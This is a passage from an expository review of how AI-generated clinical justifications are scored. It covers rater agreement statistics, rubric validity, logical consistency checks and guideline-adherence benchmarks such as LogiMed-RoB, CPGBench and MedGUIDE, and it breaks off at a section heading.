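Justification A scores 5 for logic, guideline adherence and timeline. It might get a 4 for relevance, because it mentions a fever, which the rule does not require for this organism. But many raters would give it a 5, since most clinicians would expect a fever to be mentioned.

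Justification B scores 1 for both timeline and logic because its date is wrong, 3 for guideline adherence because the day count is missing, and 3 for relevance because of the diabetes and the cough. The average is 4.75 for A and 2 for B, although both decisions are correct.

The rubric used by Cui and colleagues might not distinguish between them. It awards 10 points for a correct diagnosis, and raters score the reasoning separately only when the diagnosis is partly correct. A careful rater could still mark B down, because the description of a 10 mentions a "supporting rationale", but the separate scores for logic and relevance would not apply.

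Because the qualities overlap, B loses marks twice for one wrong date, and a justification can lose them three times. If A had the same wrong date and called 8 March "the line's second day", it would score 1 for timeline and 1 for logic. It would also score 1 for guideline adherence, because two days do not meet the criterion. Its total would fall from 19 to 7.

One way researchers have tried to limit this is to keep a low score on one quality from automatically lowering the others. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* took this approach when grading answers to patients' questions about vision loss. It should stop a bad first impression from affecting the other scores, but it would not help here, because the wrong date produces three separate faults.

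Jiang and colleagues propose that raters count an error under every quality whose definition it meets, but record the error once and list the scores it affected. This seems the better solution when the scores are kept separate, because a reader can see that several low scores came from one mistake. It does not work for a total score, which would still count the mistake more than once.

### Training raters and measuring agreement

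Raters need practice even with a clear rubric. For PDSQI-9, three senior physicians scored three example cases and used them to train the raters in a live session. The raters could then ask questions, and each scored three more cases independently. They started on the main set only after they agreed on these three.

Jiang and colleagues propose that developers who change the rubric after seeing how it works should keep the original scores, rescore every affected response, and measure agreement on new material. Otherwise the developers would be testing the rubric on the cases they had used to improve it.

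The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same score, but this can be misleading. If each gave a 5 to 90% of justifications at random, both would give a 5 to the same justification 81% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

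Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 1 as no better than a 0 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose that two raters score 100 justifications from 0 to 2:

| | Rater 2: 0 | Rater 2: 1 | Rater 2: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Rater 1: 1 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Rater 1: 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 70 and would agree on 39.5 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395), or 0.50. Whenever they disagree, they differ by one level. Weighted kappa is 0.60 if a one-level gap counts half as much as a two-level gap, and 0.72 if it counts a quarter as much. Both weightings are common, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study states the weights.

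Cui and colleagues report high weighted kappas, 0.9 for diagnosis and 0.8 for treatment. But most of the points in their rubric depend on whether the answer is correct, so the kappas are weak evidence of how well the two raters agreed on the reasoning.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more common when there are several raters or many levels. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the raters. An ICC of 0.8 means that about 80% of the variation reflects the texts. The ICC has several versions, which differ in two ways that matter here.

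A reliability figure can describe a single rater or the average of several. The figure for an average is higher because averaging cancels out some of the individual raters' errors. PDSQI-9's ICC of 0.867 is for the average of its raters. For five raters, the equivalent figure for one is 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57. The study's Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is close to this single-rater figure, at 0.575. A hospital that has one clinician score each justification should expect reliability closer to 0.57 than to 0.87.

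The versions also differ in how they treat raters who differ in strictness. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, some versions treat this as perfect consistency and others as disagreement. The version used for PDSQI-9 ignores such differences, while the one in *TRIAGE* penalises them.

The two clinicians in *TRIAGE* rated 120 rationales, with ICCs of 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness. The correctness figure probably overstates their disagreement. One clinician gave 87.5% of the rationales the top score of 5 for correctness, and the ICC can be low when scores vary little, even if raters mostly agree. Agreement on correctness was 0.59 on Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided scores.

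The weak agreement limits what the study can show. The clinicians rated GPT-5.1's rationales as more helpful than the trained model's (4.73 against 4.55), but Jang and colleagues report that this advantage came from only one of the two clinicians. The rubric's anchors may also have been too loose. When language models acted as judges using the same rubric, their scores barely separated the methods, so the team switched to a version of Revised-IDEA for those judges.

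Revised-IDEA shows that better design can improve agreement. According to the review by Jiang and colleagues, studies of the original IDEA tool reported ICCs of 0.53 to 0.64, and the revised version reached 0.84. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, 2025) reports ICCs of 0.77 to 0.84 for two parts of the revised tool, used on trainee doctors' notes at two institutions. One of those parts, the differential diagnosis, has anchors that are easy to check because the top score requires specific diagnoses in an explicit order of priority. Schaye's team merged the original scores for explaining the leading diagnosis and explaining the alternatives, because the available AI models would have struggled to tell them apart. This made automatic scoring easier but removed a distinction that a teacher might want.

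Spearman correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts by comparing the ranks of their scores. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. If one rater gives three justifications 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is 1 even though the raters never agree on a score. The measure is useful for ranking models but can't show whether a justification is good enough to use. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between clinicians and language model judges of 0.34 to 0.39 for timeline precision and about 0.12 for completeness.

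### Testing whether the scores mean anything

Developers also need to test validity, which is whether the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Raters can agree closely on scores that reflect something else. For example, if every rater gave longer justifications higher marks, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would be high, but the scores would partly reflect length.

The validation of PDSQI-9 is a good model for building a rubric, although the instrument scores summaries rather than justifications for decisions. Nine experts, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted an existing instrument for doctors' notes over three rounds of revision, adding scores for citations and stigmatising language. Three senior physicians then tried out the drafts until they agreed on the wording.

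Next, the team needed summaries that ranged from good to bad, because testing a rubric only on good summaries can't show whether it detects faults. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B wrote 200 summaries of real patients' notes. Some prompts contained instructions for writing a good summary, and others contained instructions to make mistakes, such as inventing or omitting facts.

Seven physicians rated the summaries. The study gives the total as 779 summaries, but since there were only 200, this is probably the number of separate ratings. A junior physician typically took about 11 minutes over each one. The main results were:

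- The best summaries scored clearly higher than the worst.
- Junior and senior physicians' scores did not differ significantly on the 48 summaries used to compare them.
- Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, organisation and brevity, as the team expected.
- The scores tended to rise and fall together (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879, where 1 is the maximum).

The gap between the best and worst summaries is weaker evidence for the rubric than it seems. GPT-4o wrote the best ones with error-free prompts, and two smaller models wrote the worst with instructions to make mistakes. Almost any sensible rubric would separate those, but telling a good justification from one with a single wrong date is much harder.

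The developers take the high Cronbach's alpha as a sign that the items all measure the quality of a summary. But in a rubric meant to separate four qualities, scores that tend to rise and fall together could also mean that raters form one overall impression and repeat it for each item. A more direct test would be to plant one fault at a time, such as an irrelevant diagnosis, and check that the matching score falls.

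Agreement also varied widely between the qualities. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.765 for citations, which a rater can check one by one, but 0.394 for accuracy and 0.308 for "synthesized", the quality closest to reasoning. Raters often disagreed about whether the notes gave the model an opportunity to synthesise information, and were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. So a strong overall figure can hide weak agreement on synthesis, the quality that matters most for justifications.

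Nobody can run a study like this for every patient, so case-specific checklists need a simpler test. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one. A clinician picks the best and worst notes for a case, and a language model scores each note three times against the clinician's checklist. The team accepts the checklist only if the best note's lowest score is higher than the worst note's highest. This removes checklists that don't reliably separate the best note from the worst, but it doesn't show that a checklist can rank the notes in between. The team did not apply this test to the checklists that a language model had written.

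### Combining the scores

Averaging the four scores can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model returned justification A for a different patient, whose line actually went in on 7 March. The justification would still be consistent, relevant and correct in how it applies the rule, but the date and the decision would both be wrong. It would score 1 for timeline accuracy and 5 for each of the other qualities, an average of 4. A justification with a small flaw in every quality would score 4 on each, which also averages 4. A clinician could safely use the second justification, but the first would lead to a false report of an infection.

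Weighting the criteria helps only a little. If timeline accuracy counted double, the averages would be 3.4 and 4, and a hospital with a pass mark of 3 would still accept both justifications.

A better remedy is a minimum score for each quality. If every quality has to reach at least 3, the justification with the false date fails and the other passes. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar rule in their rubric. If a model fails to ask for essential information, its score for seeking information can't exceed 2, however many other useful questions it asks. They acknowledge that no study has yet established this cap. They also have raters flag any safety-critical error separately, so that high scores elsewhere can't cancel it out.

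Some evidence suggests that weighting the criteria matters in practice. The review by Jiang and colleagues describes a 2026 comparison in which Ismail and colleagues had clinicians write 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety. An unweighted average would have made these models look much safer than they were.

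A drawback of minimum scores is that they make the result depend on the least reliable rating. If a rater wrongly gives a failing score 10% of the time on each of four qualities, and these mistakes are independent, a sound justification has a 34% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). This could be a problem when agreement is as low as in *TRIAGE*, so a second rater should confirm any failing score before it counts.

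Scores often don't need to be combined when comparing models. *MentalHospital* (2026), which tests models in simulated psychiatric consultations, reports five separate scores for each model so that developers can see which skills are weak. If a model scores 5 on logical consistency, guideline adherence and relevance but 1 on timeline accuracy, a developer can start by fixing how it reads dates. The average score of 4 would not reveal that problem.

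## How is logical consistency tested?

A justification can be illogical in several ways, and a single score doesn't show which one applies. In their proposed rubric, Jiang and colleagues give the lowest coherence score both to reasoning that contradicts itself and to reasoning that relies on information it never introduced. Separate tests are more informative, and there are four to consider:

| Test | An invented justification that fails it |
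|---|---|
| No statement contradicts another | "The patient has had no fever", then "the fever of 38.6°C suggests infection" |
| The statements support the decision | "The line was on its second day", with the decision "criteria met" |
| Each step follows from the last | "The patient's kidneys are failing, so the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys remove is safe" |
| The model reasons alike on repeat runs or similar patients | One run blames the central line for the infection, and another run on the same chart blames the bladder |

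### Running the four tests

A grader can find contradictions by listing the statements in a text and comparing them in pairs. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, uses a language model to extract 5 to 15 factual statements from a response and then look for pairs that can't both be true. The model is instructed to ignore opinions and interpretations. That would be a drawback for clinical justifications, where the conflict may be between two interpretations, such as "infection is unlikely" and "the culture reflects a true infection".

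Automatically checking whether the statements support the decision is harder. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four small open models to read mammograms. Each model gave a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for these images, and a one-sentence explanation. A program then worked out which category each explanation supported.

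The correct category for one exam was 0, which means that the patient needs more imaging. InternVL3-8B answered 0 but described the breast as normal, which corresponds to category 1. MedGemma-4B also described it as normal and answered 1. InternVL3-8B scores higher on accuracy for this exam, although only MedGemma-4B's answer follows from its description. The program still counted both explanations as agreeing with their answers, so a check like this can miss a conflict between the category and the findings.

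*EviGen* (2026) describes a test of the individual steps in a rationale. Each rationale lists five factors, with evidence and a sentence of reasoning for each, and ends with an overall conclusion. GPT-4o checks that each sentence follows from its evidence, and that the conclusion follows from the five factors and adds nothing new. The whole rationale fails if any of these checks fails.

Some bad reasoning steps are visible only to a reader who knows the rule being applied. In an example from *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a response cites a US guideline to recommend a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. The guideline excludes levels above 190, so it doesn't support the prescription, though the patient may well need a statin.

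A model can reach the same decision on repeat runs through different reasoning, as *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found using 150 medical exam questions, so counting matching decisions is not enough to test consistency. Automatic comparison of whole rationales mostly detects their shared topic, according to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), because two rationales about the same question discuss the same options and anatomy whether or not they agree. That paper instead compared only the concluding claims. It extracted them with a fixed rule because a model summarising its own reasoning might leave out the inconsistency.

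### Deriving a verdict from the model's own answers

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, built a more rigorous test of whether a model's statements support its decision. Their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, covers risk of bias in clinical trials, meaning the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported a trial distorted its result. It uses RoB 2, a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. RoB 2 has three stages:

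1. The reviewer answers 22 small questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones, and otherwise the reviewer marks them "not applicable".
2. Rules turn the answers into a verdict for each of five domains: low risk, some concerns or high risk.
3. The overall verdict is usually the worst of the five.

In the benchmark, the model answers the small questions and also gives a verdict for each domain. A program applies the rules to the model's answers and compares the resulting verdict with the one the model gave. This part needs no expert because it only compares the model's answers with its verdicts.

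Huang and colleagues use three measures of consistency. Below, N is the number of assessments, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- The condition-aware ratio (CAR) is the share of conditional questions that the model skips when it should and answers when it should. There are ten per assessment, so CAR = Σ 1[a = NA ⇔ v = 0] / 10N, where a is the model's answer, NA is "not applicable", and v is 0 if the question doesn't apply.
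- Logical fidelity (LF) is the share of stated domain verdicts that match the derived ones: LF = Σ 1[stated = derived] / 5N.
- The verification rate (VR) is the share of overall verdicts that match the worst domain verdict: VR = Σ 1[overall = worst domain] / N.

Take an invented trial in which participants and staff knew who was getting which treatment. The model answers that nobody departed from the planned treatment because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate. Under the official rules from Cochrane (2019), these answers mean low risk for the second domain, but the model states "some concerns":

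| Domain | Derived from the answers | Stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Low | Low |
| Departures from planned treatment | Low | Some concerns |
| Missing data | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Measurement of the outcome | Low | Low |
| Selective reporting | Low | Low |

Four of the five verdicts match, so LF is 80%. If the model also answered one question it should have skipped, CAR is 90%. An overall verdict of "some concerns" matches the worst domain, so VR is 100%. But the assessment fails the end-to-end test, which requires every check to pass.

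Huang and colleagues ran ten models on 626 assessments. The results for five of them, in percent, were:

| Model | CAR | LF | VR | Every check passed | Stated domain verdict matched experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 87.6 | 99.6 | 45.1 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 96.2 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 18.9 | 51.1 |
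| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 60.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 36.8 |

Huang and colleagues call the best model's fall from 98.9% to 45.1% "catastrophic". Much of the fall occurs because small error rates compound when every check has to pass. Multiplying Gemini 3.1 Pro's LF scores for the five domains gives 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five of its verdicts matched (46.8%). One domain, departures from planned treatment, accounts for most of the fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.5% on it and between 88% and 99% on the others. Without that domain, the product would be about 81%.

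The scoring of that domain may be wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example of inconsistency in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were the same as in the invented trial and its stated judgement was "low risk". They say that these answers imply "some concerns", but under Cochrane's rules they imply low risk, so the model was consistent. Their conditions for asking two of the domain's questions also differ from Cochrane's. If the scoring program contains the same mistake as the printed example, the LF and end-to-end figures are unreliable.

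The VR scores need caution too. The test is easy, because a separate prompt gives the model the five domain verdicts and asks only for the overall one. Some answers scored as failures may also be legitimate. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had "some concerns" in four domains and concluded "high risk", which Cochrane's handbook allows. In its chapter *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) write that concerns in several domains can add up to high risk, and that reviewers can override the proposed verdicts if they give reasons.

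Huang and colleagues also count how often a model's stated verdict was correct while its derived verdict was wrong, which would be direct evidence of right answers with faulty support. However, this count is inconsistent with their other results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they report that exactly one of the two verdicts was correct in 29.1% of cases. The verdicts must differ in all of those cases, but an LF of 87.6% means that they differed in only 12.4% of cases.

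### What carries over to patients' charts

The method should work wherever someone can turn a written rule into code. For a central-line infection, the model could report the organism, the date of the line, the date of the culture and any other source of infection, and a program could count the days and apply the rule. Given the dates in justification B (line on 7 March, culture on 8 March), the program would return "criteria not met" and flag the conflict with the stated "criteria met". Surveillance may suit the method better than risk of bias does, because CDC doesn't let clinical impression override its criteria.

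A hospital could go further and use the derived decision instead of the model's own. In LogiMed-RoB, this helped weaker models most. Verdicts derived from Llama 3.3 70B's answers matched the experts 57.7% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the verdicts it stated. The gain was 2.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost zero for GPT 5.1.

The percentages don't apply directly to patient charts. A trial report is one finished document, while a chart contains notes by many people who may contradict one another, so even the small questions can be harder to answer. Most diagnoses also can't be derived from a fixed rule. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would need adapting for probabilistic clinical judgements.

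### Clinical reasoning graphs

Even without a fixed rule, researchers can test whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested this on five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model diagnosed 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, which produced 750 reasoning traces in total.

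GPT-5.4 then turned each trace into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are findings, diagnoses, general descriptors such as "acute-onset", features that distinguish one diagnosis from another, and cited evidence. An edge can mean that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it, distinguishes between two diagnoses or triggers a rethink. Three more types of edge record whether the rethink made a diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither.

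In one trace, the model first favoured idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, at 60%. It then noted nodules and enlarged lymph nodes. In the graph, edges mark these findings as evidence against the first diagnosis and for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Another edge leads to a step where the model reconsiders, and sarcoidosis with scarring then becomes the main diagnosis at 65%. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces and found 98.4% of the edges correct.

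The similarity of two graphs is a weighted average of five parts:

S = 0.35M + 0.30D + 0.15F + 0.10Q + 0.10R

M compares the mix of connection types, and R compares the share of edges that distinguish between diagnoses. D, F and Q measure the overlap in diagnoses, findings and descriptors, respectively. Each is the number of items in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. If one graph has fever, cough and rash and the other has fever, cough and headache, F is 2/4, or 0.5.

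Patel found that the average graph similarity was almost the same for pairs of cases from the same clinical group (0.475) and pairs from different groups (0.472). Similarity also barely varied with correctness. When two models both diagnosed the same case correctly, their graphs had an average similarity of 0.488, compared with 0.484 when both were wrong.

The score hardly depends on clinical content, so these results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, and there is little reason to expect the score to track correctness. With the prompt that asked for structured reflection, the average score within a clinical group was 0.456. M and R contributed about 0.40 of this. Another 0.05 came from pairs in which neither graph had any descriptors, which count as identical. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed less than 0.002. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, slightly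 higher than the real ones.

Patel reports this breakdown and claims only that the graphs show no detectable pattern of shared reasoning. Even the tiny overlap in content is hard to interpret, because the clinical groups are broad (one consists of five lung cases) and two cases in a group may have little in common. The extraction is also noisy. When GPT-5.4 processed the same trace twice, the content overlap was only 0.43.

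### Is varied reasoning a fault?

Clinicians also reason differently about similar patients, and Patel had no clinicians to compare the models with. Some variation is desirable, because two patients with the same pneumonia may need different reasoning if one is pregnant. Patel's prompt for structured reflection may have improved the traces, which contained 33% more analysis of what distinguishes the possible diagnoses, even though they became no more alike across cases.

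Variation between runs on the same chart is clearly a fault when the model states different facts. If it dates the line to 3 March on one run and 7 March on the next, at least one justification is wrong. Variation in the steps is also a fault when a written rule fixes them, as in surveillance. Differences in order, wording or emphasis matter much less, so a repeat-run test should compare the key facts and the criteria applied.

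Even harmless variation in reasoning makes the model harder to check. Patel points out that if reasoning differs between similar cases, an audit of one case may not apply to the next. A hospital would then have to read more justifications before relying on them.

### Consistent but false

A justification can pass all four tests and still be false, because none of them requires checking it against the patient's chart. In *EviGen*, the judge doesn't receive the patient's record. A model that misreads the date of a central line the same way on every run would still pass the repeat-run test.

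LogiMed-RoB gives an idea of how often a consistent verdict can still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated verdicts matched its own answers 87.6% of the time but matched the experts' verdicts only 67.9% of the time. So at least 19.7% of its verdicts were consistent with its answers but differed from the experts'. Not all of these are errors, since reviewers who use RoB 2 often disagree with one another. In Nam and colleagues' mammography study, the answer and the explanation were both wrong for 56% to 92% of the BI-RADS questions, depending on the model. Those models were small, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

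Huang and colleagues therefore tested the use of evidence separately, on 1,048 items from an older version of the tool. The model had to pick out the sentences that justified its verdict, and a program compared them with the sentences experts had chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict but chose poorly matching sentences in 35.5% of all items. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which is too harsh, because they required an overlap of at least 0.8, and a model that picked the experts' one sentence plus another relevant one would score only 0.5. The opposite failure is more informative. When the sentences matched well, the models still gave the wrong verdict in 18.6% to 40.1% of cases.

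Fixing an inconsistency without checking the chart can also introduce a new error. In justification B, the date of 7 March conflicts with "criteria met". Someone who saw only the text could resolve the conflict by changing the decision to "criteria not met", which would make the justification consistent but replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

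## How is guideline adherence scored?

A justification can go wrong at several points when it applies a guideline. Take a simplified rule and an invented patient. A stroke guideline recommends a clot-dissolving drug within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, unless the patient has had major surgery in the past two weeks. A man arrives four hours after his symptoms began. Surgeons replaced his hip six days ago, so he should not get the drug. To reach that conclusion by following the guideline, a model has to do five things:

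| Task | How a model could fail |
|---|---|
| Find the right guideline | It applies a guideline for heart attacks |
| Use the current version | It applies an old limit of three hours |
| State the criteria correctly | It leaves out the exception for surgery |
| Match them to the patient | It states the exception but overlooks the hip replacement |
| Reach the action they imply | It notes that the surgery rules out the drug, then recommends the drug |

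Some of these failures don't change the action in this case. A model that used the old limit would still withhold the drug from this man, but it would also withhold it from a patient who arrived after four hours and had not had surgery. The failures also need different remedies. A hospital can give the model the current guideline, but that won't help if the model overlooks the hip replacement.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

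Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, built CPGBench, a test that scores some of these tasks separately. They collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 in nine countries and regions or by two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from them. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient, with a marker where this happens.

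One of the recommendations is a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged six months or older who has no contraindications. In an invented conversation, a patient with asthma might ask how to stay well this winter, and the clinician might suggest the vaccine. Each conversation serves two tests:

- For detection, the model reads the whole conversation without the marker. It has to identify the recommendation and give the title of the guideline it comes from.
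- For adherence, the model sees only the part before the clinician's advice and writes the next reply, with no further instructions. It scores 1 if the reply includes the recommendation (here, the vaccine) and 0 if not.

GPT-4o marked the answers. The results for five of the eight models, in percent, were:

| Model | Recommendation detected | Correct title | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
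| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days, detection was higher but adherence was slightly lower (61.3% for GPT-5). All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

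Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. There is reason to doubt this, because the text in the detection test already contains the recommendation, so a careful reader who had never seen the guideline could find it. Asking for the guideline's title is a better test of knowledge, though a strict one, because the model has to recall it from memory. Title scores were low, so a grader should check any guideline a justification cites.

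The adherence score can be too low or too high. Only the next reply counts, so a model that sensibly asked about allergies first would score 0. A model can also score 1 without knowing the guideline. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases involving guidelines published after GPT-4o's release and found several reasons why it could still appear to follow them. Some guidelines repeated older advice, and others required mainly tact, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In one case, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, an immunotherapy for a cancer of the eye, but the judge accepted a general mention of immunotherapy.

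To check the judge, clinicians and postgraduate medical students scored 600 responses for each task. Kappa between the judge and these raters was 0.84 for detection, 0.62 for titles and 0.70 for adherence. These kappas exclude responses to which the raters gave half marks, a score the judge could not give. For adherence, about 44% of responses got half marks, and the judge scored 57% of these as 0 and the rest as 1, so the kappa of 0.70 covers only the clearer cases. The human raters agreed more closely with one another on adherence (0.81), which suggests that a score for partial adherence would be workable.

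### Following a decision tree

Many guidelines are decision trees, in which facts about the patient determine which branch to follow and each branch ends in an action. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 55 trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, covering 17 cancers. GPT-4o listed every route through each tree, and several models invented patients to fit the routes. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained. Each asks the tested model to choose a patient's next step from all the actions in the relevant tree, so each wrong option would be right for a somewhat different patient.

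GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models, with 64.4% correct. When Li and colleagues put the relevant tree in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 77.5%, though another model scored highest, at 78.3%. The improvement roughly shows how many errors came from not knowing the guideline. The remaining errors came from misapplying it or from faults in the questions.

Some questions are probably faulty. In a published example about a leukaemia patient, the question text includes the plan to start arsenic trioxide, and the correct answer for the next step is arsenic trioxide. Six annotators rated the clinical quality of 500 questions to train the model that filtered the rest, but only one of them, a third-year student, was at a medical school.

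MedGUIDE scores only the option a model chooses, but Li and colleagues also publish GPT-4.1's explanation for one case. A 16-year-old had Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, which had spread to his lungs. A scan after treatment showed that the lung tumours had gone. For patients with this complete response, the guideline suggests considering radiation to the whole of both lungs. Without the guideline, GPT-4.1 chose chemotherapy with palliative surgery, on the grounds that the original spread made the outlook poor and that lung radiation is toxic.

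This explanation mentions the clear scan but doesn't use it to choose the branch, though Li and colleagues say it overlooked the complete response. A grader who checked only whether the deciding fact appeared in the text would miss the error.

Some newer tests score the steps leading to an action as well as the action itself. Chen and colleagues give the model a guideline and compare the steps it writes with a reference pathway, using 42,353 cases built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. *MedGuideX* (2026) is stricter. A response with the correct action still scores 0 if it omits the decisive reason, follows the wrong branch of the guideline, or contradicts a decisive fact about the patient.

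*MedGuideX* also tests each case in three versions. Two of them each change one fact from the original, but only one of these changes should alter the action. For the stroke patient, one variant could move the hip replacement from six days ago to ten, and the other could move it to six months ago. A model that had only learned to associate recent-sounding operations with "no drug" might handle the original and the ten-day version correctly but fail on the six-month version, where the guideline recommends the drug.

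### What the reasons add to an error rate

The 2025 stroke study, *Evaluating Accuracy and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, shows what a developer can learn from the reasons behind the errors. Four models and six specialists reviewed 80 real cases and decided whether each patient should have thrombolysis (the clot-dissolving drug), thrombectomy (mechanical removal of the clot), or both. Their accuracy was:

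| | Thrombectomy | Thrombolysis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the best model on thrombectomy | 87% | 78% |
| Neurologists | 81% | 80% |
| Neuroradiologists | 84% | 76% |

From these figures, DeepSeek R1 seems about as good as the specialists at both decisions. However, in the analysis of the models' reasoning, most thrombectomy errors were clinically reasonable, while most thrombolysis errors came from not following the guideline. A developer might therefore leave the thrombectomy reasoning alone and work on how the models apply the thrombolysis criteria.

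The reference standard was the treatment the hospital had chosen, which may have departed from the guideline. A model that followed the guideline in such a case would be marked wrong. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reduced this problem by having two senior stroke clinicians check whether the treatments were consistent with guidelines. They discussed unclear cases to decide whether to include them. This check makes the reference standard more reliable, but it may exclude patients whose doctors had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

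That study also tried to improve adherence by giving models a case summary, four reasoning steps based on guidelines, and a fixed list of treatment options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 83.0%. Because this comparison added all three at once, the guideline steps may account for only part of the gain.

### Ratings of overall alignment

Models do much better when experts rate how well a whole answer fits the guidelines. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 short cases written by nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. For guideline alignment, the Kenyan doctors' answers averaged 2.86, while the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest.

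The comparison favoured the models in several ways. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which left more room for recommended steps. The models' prompt also mentioned local guidelines. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. The raters agreed poorly with each other. Weighted kappa across the 11 qualities they scored ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'.

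Vignettes also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as taking a history, examining the patient, deciding under time pressure, and finding a substitute when the clinic has run out of a drug. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible adaptation to limited resources. But the raters scored attention to local conditions and resources separately, and o3 did better there too (4.86 against 4.33), so adaptation probably doesn't fully explain the doctors' low scores.

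These ratings are compatible with the lower scores on CPGBench, because a long answer can fit the guidelines well overall and still omit the one recommendation it is scored on in CPGBench.

### Turning a guideline into a checklist

A checklist makes it easier to see why an answer lost marks. Schubert, Soyka and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*, developed a method for checking medical reports that could also work for justifications:

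1. A language model extracts the diagnosis and suggests a guideline.
2. A medical expert chooses the guideline, and ordinary software retrieves it.
3. The model turns the guideline into a checklist, unless it already is one.
4. The model checks the report against each item.
5. A medical expert verifies the result.

GPT-4 suggested an existing guideline for only 12 of 17 simulated headache reports, so an expert makes the final choice. It judged 67 of 77 checklist items correctly (87%). On four reports physicians had written about other conditions, it judged 24 of 31 correctly (77%). The samples are small and the model is old, but the separate results show where a human is most needed.

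Keeping the guideline outside the model also simplifies updates, because the hospital only has to replace the document. The method suits lists of diagnostic criteria, such as those for headaches, better than decision trees. In a tree, some criteria apply only on certain branches, so a flat checklist could penalise a justification for leaving out a criterion that did not apply.

### Old and altered guidelines

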